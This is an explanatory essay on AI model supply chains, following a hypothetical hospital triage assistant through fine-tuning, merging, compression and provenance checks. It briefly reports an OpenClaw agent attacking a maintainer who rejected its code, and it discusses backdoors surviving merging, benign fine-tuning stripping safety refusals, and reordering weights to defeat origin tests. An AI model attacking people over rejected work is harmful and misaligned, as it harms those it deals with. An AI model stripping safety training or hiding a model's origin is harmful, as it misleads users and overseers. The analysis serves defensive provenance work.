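Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new examples are harmless and the person doing it means no harm. Later work has confirmed this repeatedly, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

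Fine-tuning a model on just 100 harmless examples can undo much of its safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports this result for models that had refused every harmful request in a standard test before all their weights were fine-tuned. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training did less damage than choosing at random, but the models still complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests. The researchers had done the original safety training themselves, so commercial models may hold up better.

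*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed reasons why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the weights, and a model may revert towards what it learned in its much longer pre-training. Refusals would then be easy to disturb, while fine-tuning on harmless examples may barely change how a model with a backdoor responds to a rare trigger. The experiments on refusals and backdoors used different models and tests, so they can't establish which is more durable. They show that one round of ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training and leave part of a backdoor in place.

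Unlike a backdoor, lost refusals are easy to detect, because the owner can test the base model and the derived one with the same harmful requests. The loss matters little for a triage assistant that reads only nurses' notes. If the hospital later let patients chat with it, the base model's published safety scores would be a poor guide to its behavior.

### Duties that come with a licence

A restriction in the start-up's licence will normally still apply to merged and compressed copies of its model, even without the notice. A merged model can be subject to the licences of all its parent models, and their terms may conflict.

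It is less clear whether licence duties carry over through distillation, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. Some licences cover distillation anyway. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it to begin the new model's name with "Llama". Such a term binds the person who accepted it, but it is doubtful whether it binds a stranger who later downloads the student. A new owner can find most of these duties by reading the licences, if it knows all the model's ancestors.

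### What passes under each method

Most of the experiments concern fine-tuning, so the table's entries for merging and compression rest mainly on how those methods change the weights. Averaging a clean model with weights w and a backdoored copy with weights w + Δ gives w + Δ/2. Half of the harmful change will be enough to keep the backdoor working in some cases but not others. Compression rounds every weight slightly and leaves most behaviour intact, but it could weaken a behaviour that depends on small differences in the weights.

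| Property | Fine-tuning or adapter | Merging | Compression | Distillation | In the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable code | May pass, if the developer copies old files | May pass, if the developer copies old files | May pass, and the repackager can add more | Lost, unless the developer copies old files | The hospital can scan the file and read its template |
| Backdoor | May pass, usually weaker | May pass | May pass | May pass, if the teacher's examples reveal it | Unknown, and 500 ordinary cases will probably not show it |
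| Visible bias | Passes, unless new examples correct it | May pass | Passes | Passes, if it affects the teacher's answers | The hospital can test for it in groups with enough patients |
| Hidden trait | May pass | Unknown | Unknown | May pass, most strongly with a shared base | Unknown, because no record names the model that wrote the practice notes |
| Memorised data | May pass | May pass | May pass | May pass, if the teacher repeats it | Unknown, because the start-up did not list its medical texts |
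| Safety training | May pass, often much weaker | Unknown | May pass | Lost, unless the examples include refusals | The hospital can compare the file with the base model |
| Licence duties | Pass | Pass from every parent | Pass | May pass by contract | Known for the base model, uncertain for the finished file |

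## The argument that the risk is structural, and the objections to it

People who call the risk structural think much of it would remain even if everyone in the supply chain were careful. The hospital does not know whether its file contains a backdoor, a hidden trait or a real patient's details, and this could be true even if no supplier did anything wrong. It could demand better work from the most careless supplier, perhaps the start-up that did not list its medical texts, but on this view that would help only a little.

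### Careful people in the same jobs

A structural cause creates risk through the way people divide and record their work, even when each of them acts reasonably. It differs from individual error, where a more careful person in the same job would have avoided the harm. The company behind LiteLLM, for example, could have prevented the October attack by cancelling its exposed key. A structural cause also differs from malice, where someone intends the harm, as the people behind the fake Privacy Filter did.

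Imagining every participant replaced by a careful one, with the division of work and the records unchanged, helps to separate these causes. The careful participants do their own jobs well and tell the truth, but they have no more time or information than the people they replace, so any risk that remains is structural.

Suppose careful people supply the triage assistant, and the base model recognises 92% of the most urgent cases. The start-up, the adapter's author and the volunteer group each compare their result with the model they received, and each accepts a loss of up to two percentage points. The finished model may then recognise only 86%. Nobody agreed to the total loss of six points, and it went unnoticed because nobody compared the finished model with the base model. If the hospital tests the finished model on 50 such cases, it should expect seven misses instead of four, a difference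 that could easily be due to chance.

Many incidents have more than one kind of cause. A careful engineer at Irregular would have closed the open internet connection, but the mistake affected four laboratories because they all used the same firm.

The thought experiment makes more sense if it replaces only the people who build, publish, check and use the parts, and treats attackers as part of the surroundings. If honest people replaced the attackers too, every backdoor would disappear, and no weakness to attack could count as structural. The question is then how easily an attacker could deceive careful people.

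A harder objection is that the experiment assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it keeps the records as they are when careful uploaders would have written better ones. This is partly right, since missing records result from many individual omissions, and more careful people would make fewer of them. But they would work under the same deadlines, which were the most common obstacle in Ajibode and colleagues' survey, and they could not recover a script that somebody had already deleted. Their records would also be unsigned, so the hospital could not tell them from a careless person's. The case for a structural cause is therefore stronger for records that cannot be checked than for missing records.

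### The argument in five steps

The argument has five premises:

1. People build AI systems from parts whose behaviour they cannot work out by reading them.
2. The records that would let them check a part's origin are mostly missing.
3. They therefore rely on substitutes, such as a familiar name or a respected ancestor.
4. Most of these substitutes are cheap to fake, and when one is wrong, nothing alerts the user.
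5. No single participant has the knowledge, the power and the incentive to repair this.

If all five claims are true, the risk comes from the arrangement rather than from any particular person in it. The argument does not establish how large the risk is.

Open-source software looks like a counterexample. Programmers have installed strangers' libraries for decades, mostly without reading them, and banks and hospitals depend on the resulting software. This counts against the first premise, because code that nobody reads is as opaque to its users as a file of weights. It also counts against the fifth, because programmers eventually built tools to manage the problem.

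Software differs from a model in that someone can read the code when there is a reason to. After Zafran reported the flaws in Diffusers, the maintainers could find the faulty lines and correct them. If the triage assistant underrated chest pain in women, nobody could find the faulty weights with the same confidence. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the separable parts, spare suppliers and established practices that help people isolate and correct a failure. They also point out that developers increasingly train models on other models' outputs, and that different sources can produce the same output. A practice note about a 54-year-old man with chest pain could have come from dozens of models, and its wording might not show which.

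Open-source software is a good model for the ordinary code in AI systems, such as model-loading libraries and chat templates. It also shows that a structural risk can shrink without anyone becoming more careful. Programmers now record the exact versions of their libraries mostly because a tool does it for them.

The second premise faces a different objection, which is that dishonest suppliers can falsify records. The fake Privacy Filter had an excellent model card. If complete records don't stop an impostor, missing records can hardly be what makes people vulnerable. The objection is correct for anything an uploader simply types in, so the second premise has to be about records that somebody can check. Unsigned records are still useful when they come from honest suppliers, as most suppliers are. If the author of the practice notes had named the model that wrote them, the hospital could have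 judged the risk of a hidden trait, though it would have had to take the author's word for it.

The third premise does not follow from the first two, because people could refuse to use parts they cannot check. The hospital, for example, managed without a triage assistant before and could do so again. But most people use such parts anyway. When researchers examined the code of projects using flagged models, none of the common habits they found included checking a model's origin.

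The word "most" in the fourth premise allows for signals that are hard to fake, such as an organisation's official account.

A more serious objection to the fourth premise is that malicious models are very rare. The November 2026 scan found five among more than three million repositories. Faking may take little effort, but few people seem to do it. The scan could not have found an unintentional fault, such as the accumulated loss of six points. The objection is still strong, because nothing in the five premises implies that a typical download is dangerous. Someone who wants a model to sort holiday photographs can reasonably ignore the argument. The argument matters more to a hospital, where one undetected fault could harm many patients.

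### Many hands and a short view

The fifth premise depends on how organisations work, which sociologists and philosophers were studying long before model hubs existed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what computers do. The best known is "many hands", the problem that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and allowing companies to own software while refusing liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits all four for machine learning.

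When Nissenbaum wrote, one company usually assembled the finished product, even if it used other people's components. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that this has changed. Many suppliers now run their part as an online service and keep control of it after the customer's product is in use, so typically nobody controls the whole. Cobbe, Veale and Singh also describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a participant cannot see. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that.

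This makes risks hard to manage, because someone has to know both how a model was developed and how people will use it. Often the supplier knows only how it was developed and the customer knows only how it will be used. Cobbe and colleagues base this argument on legal and conceptual analysis of commercial services, and do not measure how much of the supply chain anyone can see. The survey by Ajibode and colleagues offers some support for the argument in the case of downloaded models, since most respondents had not looked far up the chain.

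System prompts raise the same problem. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but sees only the one it wrote. A hospital using a vendor's chatbot might tell it to ask patients about every symptom, unaware that the vendor had told it to keep conversations short.

### Lessons from NASA and from industrial accidents

The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, after NASA had repeatedly flown with damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decision to launch and concluded that managers had made a disastrous mistake but had not committed misconduct by knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

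Part of Vaughan's explanation is "structural secrecy". As Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises it, the division of labour and the barriers between work groups and levels of management kept anyone from assembling the whole picture. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The start-up and the adapter's author could both answer any question the hospital asked, and the hospital might still never learn that the two had defined "urgent" differently in their tests.

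Vaughan also described how people become used to warning signs. Each flight that returned safely with a damaged seal made the damage seem more acceptable. Developers who have loaded dozens of flagged models without trouble may come to accept a scanner's warnings in the same way, though nobody seems to have studied this.

Something close to the thought experiment happened at NASA in 2003, when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes Vaughan's view that the same pattern had returned, with foam strikes in place of damaged seals. Many of the people had changed in the seventeen years between the accidents, which suggests that the cause lay partly in the organisation. The comparison is imperfect because NASA had also changed some of its procedures.

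The comparison with AI is limited because NASA's managers received a warning before the Challenger launch and had the authority to cancel it. Nobody has that authority over a whole AI supply chain, although the hospital can always decide not to switch on its assistant.

The sociologist Charles Perrow emphasised the system people operate more than what they know. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are "tightly coupled" and whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees, such as nuclear power stations. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little time or slack for anyone to intervene.

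AI systems have unforeseen interactions, but their coupling varies. A project that automatically installs the newest version of LiteLLM is tightly coupled to it, and could have received the malicious October version before anyone noticed the attack. A bad change to the start-up's model would reach the hospital only when a technician chose to download a new file. Perrow's theory therefore supports the fifth premise better for online services and automatic updates than for stored files. A customer can also loosen the coupling on its own.

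### Who developers think is responsible

If the fifth premise is right, developers should tend to see preventing harm as somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found this tendency in interviews with 27 people who build AI systems. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one were men. The interviews were loosely structured, and most lasted about an hour.

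The participants agreed that AI could do harm, but they nearly always placed responsibility for it elsewhere in the chain. One of those furthest upstream compared his work to building a machine that makes pipes, which someone else might use to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who had assembled a translation demonstration from other people's parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework underneath it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought that final responsibility lay with the client. Widder and Nafus heard his remarks as statements of fact rather than excuses. Further downstream, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers kept him away from those customers.

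Some of the interviews are also relevant to the second premise. Several teams had contractors write model cards and similar documents, because developers saw the work as low-status paperwork. The person who writes a record may therefore know little about the model. Better records would not always be enough, either. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how the X-ray machines had captured the images, so could not judge the dataset's limits.

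Some developers did take responsibility. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Another let a project lapse after a developer watched the client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would track their breaks. Widder and Nafus note that she may have been the only person to look at the videos. Individual conscience can make a difference, but in the second case it depended on who happened to see the data.

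The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because they covered only twenty-seven people, recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals. They were also about harm in general, with few questions about where models came from. But they do show how a reasonable person at each stage can believe that the problem is someone else's responsibility.

Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that programmers can work on one without understanding the rest. But Hopkins and colleagues criticize AI supply chains for not being modular enough. Both can be right, because the modular work produces a model that is not itself modular. The adapter's author could finish the job and leave, but the volunteer group then merged the adapter into the start-up's weights, and the hospital cannot remove it.

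### Knowledge, power and incentive

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about risks from further up the supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and this is the only one of the three problems that honesty would solve. Suppliers may also not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' work interacts, and appear only when the system is in use.

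Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *No One to Blame*, that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions nobody can be accountable, however hard everyone tries. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and social experts (separate from Widder and Nafus's interviews), they drew up 20 conditions that produce this result. They found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running the agent.

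The score of 17 is hard to interpret, because Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues chose a system with a notorious incident and did not score a well-run one for comparison. Their claim about effort is also partly true by definition. If an arrangement counts as unaccountable only when nobody in it can answer for the outcome, no effort that leaves the arrangement unchanged can make it accountable. They accept that changing the arrangement might do so. Hopkins and colleagues are more hopeful and stress that people made these supply chains and can design them differently.

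For the triage assistant, the fifth premise comes down to what each participant knows, can do and has reason to do.

| Participant | Knowledge | Power | Incentive to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model company | Its own training data, but not the hospital's use | Can correct its own model, but not other people's copies | Weak, since disclosure may invite lawsuits |
| Start-up | Which medical texts it used | Can correct its own version | Moderate, since customers could leave |
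| Adapter's author | How they tested the adapter | Can replace the adapter | Very weak, since the account is anonymous |
| Volunteer group | Which files it merged | Can replace the compressed file | Some, since people recognise its name |
| Model hub | What the uploaders typed in | Can set conditions for uploads | Mixed, since strict conditions may drive uploaders away |
| Hospital | Its patients, and how nurses use the assistant | Can switch the assistant off | Strong |

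The hospital has the strongest reason to act and the least information about the file. The hub comes closest to an exception to the fifth premise, because one change to its rules would affect every later upload. But the hub did not observe the start-up choosing its medical texts, so it could require an answer about them but could not verify it on its own.

### Closed laboratories

Companies that keep their models private also have gaps in their records. If a laboratory that does most of its work in-house is no better documented than one that relies on outsiders, that reliance may not be the cause of the problem. This is an objection to the second premise and to the idea that the risk comes from dividing work among organisations.

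Few laboratories are as self-contained as the objection assumes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all bought training data from Mercor, and all three used Irregular's tests. There may be many more such ties, because Cen and colleagues could map only those that appear in public documents. A large company can have the same problem internally. NASA was a single agency, and the barriers Vaughan described were between its own work groups and levels of management.

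The division of work therefore seems to matter more than the boundary between companies, which weakens any claim that open models are especially risky. A closed laboratory does have one advantage, in that its managers can order every team to hand over its records. But an outsider cannot see whether they have done so, and a hospital that bought access to a closed model would probably know less about that model's origins than about the file it uses now.

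### What a contract can settle

Contracts are the most practical answer to the fifth premise. The hospital could pay the start-up to list its medical texts, report any faults it finds and compensate patients for harm. This would give the start-up an incentive and the hospital some of the knowledge it lacks.

It works best between known companies of similar strength. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large AI providers usually offer small customers standard take-it-or-leave-it terms. These terms let the provider change or withdraw the service and accept little or no liability for what happens through its use. In data protection cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that the facts outweigh what a contract says about who is in control. But a customer would need a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation to benefit from this.

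The hospital has no contract with the adapter's author and does not know whom to sue. Even an enforceable penalty might not change much. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, criticises the assumption that people in organisations weigh a possible punishment before doing something wrong. A volunteer who compresses the withdrawn version of the start-up's model, thinking it is the right one, does not weigh any punishment.

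Assigning responsibility to someone who cannot carry it out may even make the records worse. Cobbe and colleagues made this criticism of the European Union's draft AI Act. Under the draft, a customer who used an AI service for a new purpose could become responsible for how the provider had trained and tested it. Since the customer had no access to the training, its easiest course would be to claim compliance anyway.

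Reed and colleagues would instead divide responsibility according to what each participant contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the company using the AI still primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such companies, funded their research, although the proposal would also add to suppliers' duties. Such contracts and duties make the fifth premise fairly weak for a short chain of paid, identifiable suppliers, but they weaken it much less for a chain that includes free parts from strangers.

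### Recalling a faulty dataset

Suppose someone discovers that a public dataset of medical texts contains real patients' records, and its publisher wants to warn everyone who runs a model trained on it. The publisher would have to search the hub for models that name the dataset and then look for models derived from those. On Hugging Face, 29.6% of models name a base model and 7.1% name a training dataset. If the two were independent, the share that names both would be:

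0.296 × 0.071 ≈ 0.021

Both fields would be filled in for about 2% of the 1.9 million models in Jewitt and colleagues' count, or roughly 40,000 models.

The figure is only an illustration, because the two fields are probably not independent. People who fill in one are more likely to fill in the other, and given only the two rates, the share of pages with both filled in could be anywhere from zero to 7.1%. Some models also have no base model to list. A recall can also succeed without both entries on one page, since a derived model's page may list its parent while the parent's page lists the dataset.

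More generous assumptions give a better result. If half the models on the hub are derived from others, and all the named bases belong to that half, then 59.2% of derived models name a parent. Parents are often popular, and among popular models Erfan and colleagues found a training dataset for 39.35%. The publisher could then trace this share of the models one step away from the dataset's direct users:

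0.592 × 0.3935 ≈ 0.233

Even if every entry were true, the recall would still miss more than three-quarters of them. The real share could be well above or below 23%, because these rates come from different studies and it is a guess that half the models are derived.

The hospital's file could easily be among the missing ones. The volunteer group's page names the start-up's model, but the start-up's page does not name its medical texts, so the search would end there. The hospital might settle the matter with a five-minute call to the start-up, if it had heard about the problem and thought to ask. The publisher could not make that call, because it has no list of who runs the model.

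If the warning did arrive, the hospital could switch the assistant off the same day, but a corrected version would take much longer. The start-up would have to retrain its model without the dataset. Someone would then have to adapt the urgency scale to the new version, and the adapter's author may have abandoned the account by then. Finally, the volunteer group would have to merge and compress the result.

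## Ways to make a model's origin checkable

The publisher's search for models trained on the faulty dataset would have depended on what uploaders typed in, even if the start-up's page had named its medical texts. Evidence about a model's origin can come from the author's statements, a signature or the model itself.

Declared evidence, such as the base-model field on a hub page, proves only that somebody entered it. Attested evidence is signed by a person, a training platform or a processor. The signature ties a statement to a signer and a file, but the statement may still be dishonest or mistaken. Inferred evidence comes from examining the model's files. It can show that two models are related even if their developers deny it, but it rarely shows exactly how, and it can be wrong.

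### Declared: an AI bill of materials

Two standard formats for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), CycloneDX and SPDX, were first used to list software parts. OWASP maintains CycloneDX, and the Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, which added fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. The volunteer group could describe the hospital's compressed file in either format.

| Fact | Place in CycloneDX | Place in SPDX 3.0 | Entry for the hospital's file |
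|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of part | type | AIPackage | Machine-learning model |
| Name and version | name, version | name, packageVersion | triage-five-level, 1.0 |
| Supplier | supplier | suppliedBy | The volunteer group |
| Hash of the file | hashes | verifiedUsing | SHA-256, beginning 9f2c |
| Licence | licenses | hasDeclaredLicense | Apache-2.0 |
| Parent models | pedigree, under ancestors | descendantOf | Start-up's model, version 2; urgency adapter |
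| Training data | modelCard, under datasets | trainedOn | Practice patient notes |
| Known limits | modelCard, under technicalLimitations | limitation | Blank |

CycloneDX keeps most of these facts inside the model's own entry, while SPDX 3.0 gives the dataset and the parent models their own entries and connects them with typed links. With SPDX, a program can start from a dataset and follow the "trainedOn" links to every model in the collection that used it.

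The hash is the only entry in the table that the hospital could check using only its own copy of the file. An entry naming the wrong version of the start-up's model would still be valid in both formats, and a program could not detect that the list of training data omits the start-up's medical texts.

Automatic tools do not improve the evidence. Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials in the CycloneDX format, which a program can search easily. Most are far from complete, however, and they consist largely of the uploaders' own statements.

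### Attested: signing a file and checking the signature

To let anyone confirm that a file is from version 2 of its model, the start-up could run a program that computes a hash of every file in the repository. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one weight gives an unrelated result. The chance that a particular altered file has the same hash as the original is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The program then writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest. The manifest has to cover every file, because an attacker could otherwise leave the weights alone and change the configuration or custom code undetected.

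Next, the start-up signs the manifest m with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature s:

s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = valid or invalid

Forging a signature without the private key is not feasible, but users still need to know whose public key they have. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, deals with this by issuing a certificate that links a short-lived key to an account the signer has logged in to, such as a company email account.

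The signing program then enters the signature in a public log. The log's operator can add entries, but others can detect if it removes or changes one, because a single hash summarises the whole log. A user needs about log₂ n hashes to confirm that an entry is in a log of n entries, or about 30 for a billion entries. The log does not prevent anyone from stealing a key or an account, but it lets the start-up watch for signatures in its name that it did not make.

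Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the name on the certificate and the log entry. It must load the same copy that it checked, because a gap between checking and downloading was one of the weaknesses in Diffusers. It must also be given the expected signer's name in advance. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its malware under its own name, Open-OSS, and software that accepted any valid signature would have loaded it.

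A valid signature therefore shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If the start-up had unknowingly built on a poisoned base model, it would still sign the result, and every check would succeed.

Signing would make it easier for the hospital to check whether the volunteer group had compressed the right version, though a signature alone would not prove it. The group could sign a statement that lists the hashes of the start-up's model, the adapter and the compression program, along with the settings. Anyone with those files could then repeat the merging and compression and compare the hash of the result with that of the hospital's file. A match would show that the group had used the listed files, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret because some programs give slightly different results on different computers.

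### Attestations made during training

Repeating the start-up's training would cost far more than repeating the compression, and might not produce identical weights. Several research systems instead create the record during training, and Erfan and colleagues describe four of them.

In AIBoMGen, the platform that runs the training produces a signed AI bill of materials (AIBOM), with hashes and details of the datasets, the model and the computing environment. The developer doesn't enter the list of datasets, so it is harder to lie about, but users have to trust whoever operates the platform.

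Atlas, Laminator and AICert rely partly on hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot normally read or alter. The processor hashes the program and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If a training program in this area also records what it reads and writes, the report can link three hashes:

(training program, dataset) → finished model

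Atlas records steps across a model's development in this way and adds them to a public log. Laminator produces "property cards", which resemble model cards but support their claims with hardware evidence. AICert ties the training settings and dataset hashes to the result.

A report of this kind is good evidence that a particular program used a particular dataset to produce a particular model, but it does not show what the dataset contains. For example, the hash of a set of medical texts would not reveal that 250 of the documents were poisoned. If someone later discovers the poison, however, they can use the hash to find every model whose report lists that dataset, even if the developers gave the dataset different names.

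The protection also has limits. Users must trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in protected areas of this type. The report covers only the steps that ran in the protected area, so the start-up's report would not cover the base model unless the large company had produced one for it. Nobody can add such a report to a model that already exists, so the anonymous author of the hospital's adapter would have had to arrange it before training, for the benefit of users the author had never met.

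### Inferred from configuration files

For most existing models, investigators have only the files, but a model's configuration file can contain accidental evidence of its origin. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata* reproduces the configuration file of a hobby project called rockchatbot, which still names Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. The developer evidently started from Microsoft's model, and the software kept its name in a line that the developer could have deleted in seconds.

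In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tried to recover missing metadata from traces such as configuration settings. They examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that derived models keep 98.2% of their parents' configuration settings. The few changes can indicate how a model was derived. For example, compressed models gain settings for the number of bits, and some merged models gain a list of the models they were made from.

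Their method, SemFin, records which settings the file contains, but not their values, and combines this with the tags on the hub page. A separate classifier then predicts each of five kinds of metadata. The researchers tested SemFin on 16,579 models held out of the training data and compared it with a simpler method that takes a vote among models with the same parent.

| Metadata | SemFin | Vote among models with the same parent |
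|---|---|---|
| Model type (family of architecture) | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| How the model was derived | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The voting figures cover only the 83.4% of models for which that method produced a result. SemFin produced a result for every model, but the study had already excluded models without a configuration file.

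Common categories account for much of SemFin's accuracy. In an earlier round of testing, it predicted 78.6% of licences correctly, but only 57.3% when each type of licence counted equally, so it did much worse on rare licences. The labels for how a model was derived came from keywords in its name, tags and model card, so the 83.2% measures agreement with what model authors wrote, some of which may be wrong.

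When Ajibode and colleagues used SemFin to label links that model authors had already declared, the number of chains in which they could follow how each model was derived rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Because SemFin labelled only declared links, it would not have identified the base model of a file whose author had not disclosed it.

Predicted licences also need to be used with care. If each prediction has a 74.2% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three licences right in a chain of three is about 41%. Even a correct prediction of the licence an author would have chosen doesn't give anyone permission to use the work. The predictions are more useful as suggestions that a hub could show to uploaders, who can correct them. A dishonest uploader could mislead SemFin by changing the tags or adding settings that the software ignores.

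### Inferred from the weights

Weights are harder to disguise. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed statistical tests of whether two models come from separate training runs. The null hypothesis is that the weights of the two models, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

This holds if each model began from its own random weights, even if both then learned from the same data.

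The test relies on the order of units in a layer being arbitrary. Training gives each unit some role, but which unit gets which role depends on the random starting weights. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in the same order.

For each layer, the program compares every unit in one model with every unit in the other and finds the best one-to-one matching. Let π(i) be the unit in the second model that matches unit i in the first, and let h be the number of units. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

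r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² ÷ [h(h² − 1)]

With five units, if the matching swaps units 2 and 3 and leaves the rest in place, the sum is 2 and r is 0.9. If units 1 to 5 match units 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2, the sum is 24 and r is −0.2. Real layers have thousands of units, so r is usually close to zero when the models are independent. For a layer of 11,008 units, as in the smallest Llama 2 model, it typically differs from zero by about 0.01. The program converts each layer's r into a p-value and combines the p-values across layers.

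The tester sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, the test wrongly flags one in 100 pairs of independently trained models, provided that the training treated all the units in a layer alike, as most training does. Someone comparing a model with a million others could then expect about 10,000 false alarms, which is too many. But related models usually give such small p-values that a much stricter cut-off would still detect them. A cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ reduces the expected number of false alarms to 0.0001.

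The method offers no such guarantee against missing a related pair. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It detected all 69 related pairs, including for a mathematics model that developers had made by training a version of Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. The result is impressive, but the same few models appear in many of the pairs, so it is weaker evidence than 69 separate cases would be.

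Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. One Llama 2 derivative's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than some unrelated models' predictions did.

### What defeats a comparison of weights

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the exact test by reordering the units, which doesn't affect the output. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that matches the units twice, each time using a different set of weights. Anyone reordering the units would have to rearrange both sets in the same way. If the two matchings agree, the models are probably related. This version still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced a layer with one trained from scratch, which they tried with each of 32 layers in turn. It also works for models of different sizes, and identified which Llama 3.1 layers Meta had reused in a smaller model.

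The second version has no guaranteed false-positive rate, although its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. A determined author might also evade it, since nobody can list every way to alter a model's weights without changing its output.

The test cannot detect distillation, because it counts a student that starts from new random weights as independent of its teacher. It also needs both models' weights, so customers could not have used it on Composer 2, which they could reach only through Cursor's service. When two models are related, the test cannot show which one came from the other, or whether both came from a common ancestor.

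By comparing weights, the hospital could confirm that the compressed file descends from the large company's base model, provided that compression has not distorted the units too much. The comparison would not show whether the volunteer used version 1 or version 2 of the start-up's model, because the file is related to both. If the author of the practice notes named an open-weight model, the hospital could also ask someone to compare its weights with those of the start-up's model to test whether the two share a base. A shared base would make a hidden trait more likely to pass.

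### Two disputes in South Korea

In January 2026, accusations about the origins of two models showed how much conclusions about a model's origin can depend on the statistic used. The South Korean government was funding five teams to build national AI models and required them to work from scratch. One team, Upstage, released the language model Solar Open 100B on 30 December. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Seokhyun Ko, the head of another start-up, claimed on 1 January that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared weights in the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range, and reported a similarity of 96.8% in some of them.

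Ko used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

This is a poor measure for normalisation weights, which usually start at 1 and often stay near it. Suppose that the weights in two unrelated models vary around 1 with standard deviation σ. Then the expected result is roughly:

cos(x, y) ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + σ²)

If σ is 0.18, that gives 0.969, which is close to the figure in the accusation even though the models have nothing in common. Pearson's correlation would be close to zero, because it subtracts each list's average before comparing the lists.

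Upstage made the same argument at a public session on 2 January. Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) recounts that Ko had expected unrelated models to score about 0.38, but that Upstage pointed to other models that scored about 99%. The Pearson correlation between Solar and GLM was close to zero, and the weights in question made up only about 0.0004% of the model. Ko's analysis lacked a sound baseline from models known to be unrelated, such as the 141 unrelated pairs that Zhu and colleagues used.

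A low correlation in such a small part of a model cannot prove that the rest is original. Upstage therefore also showed saved versions of the model from different stages of training, and logs it had kept with an outside service. These were Upstage's own records, but a consistent history of a long training run is much harder to invent than a line on a model card. Ko apologised the next day for going public before checking further. In the apology, as Asia Business Daily quotes it, he did not say whether he had changed his mind about the model.

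The other accusation was correct. Naver Cloud acknowledged that the vision encoder in its model, the component that processes images, came from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that developers had compared the two encoders and found a cosine similarity above 99.5% and, this time, a Pearson correlation above 98.9%.

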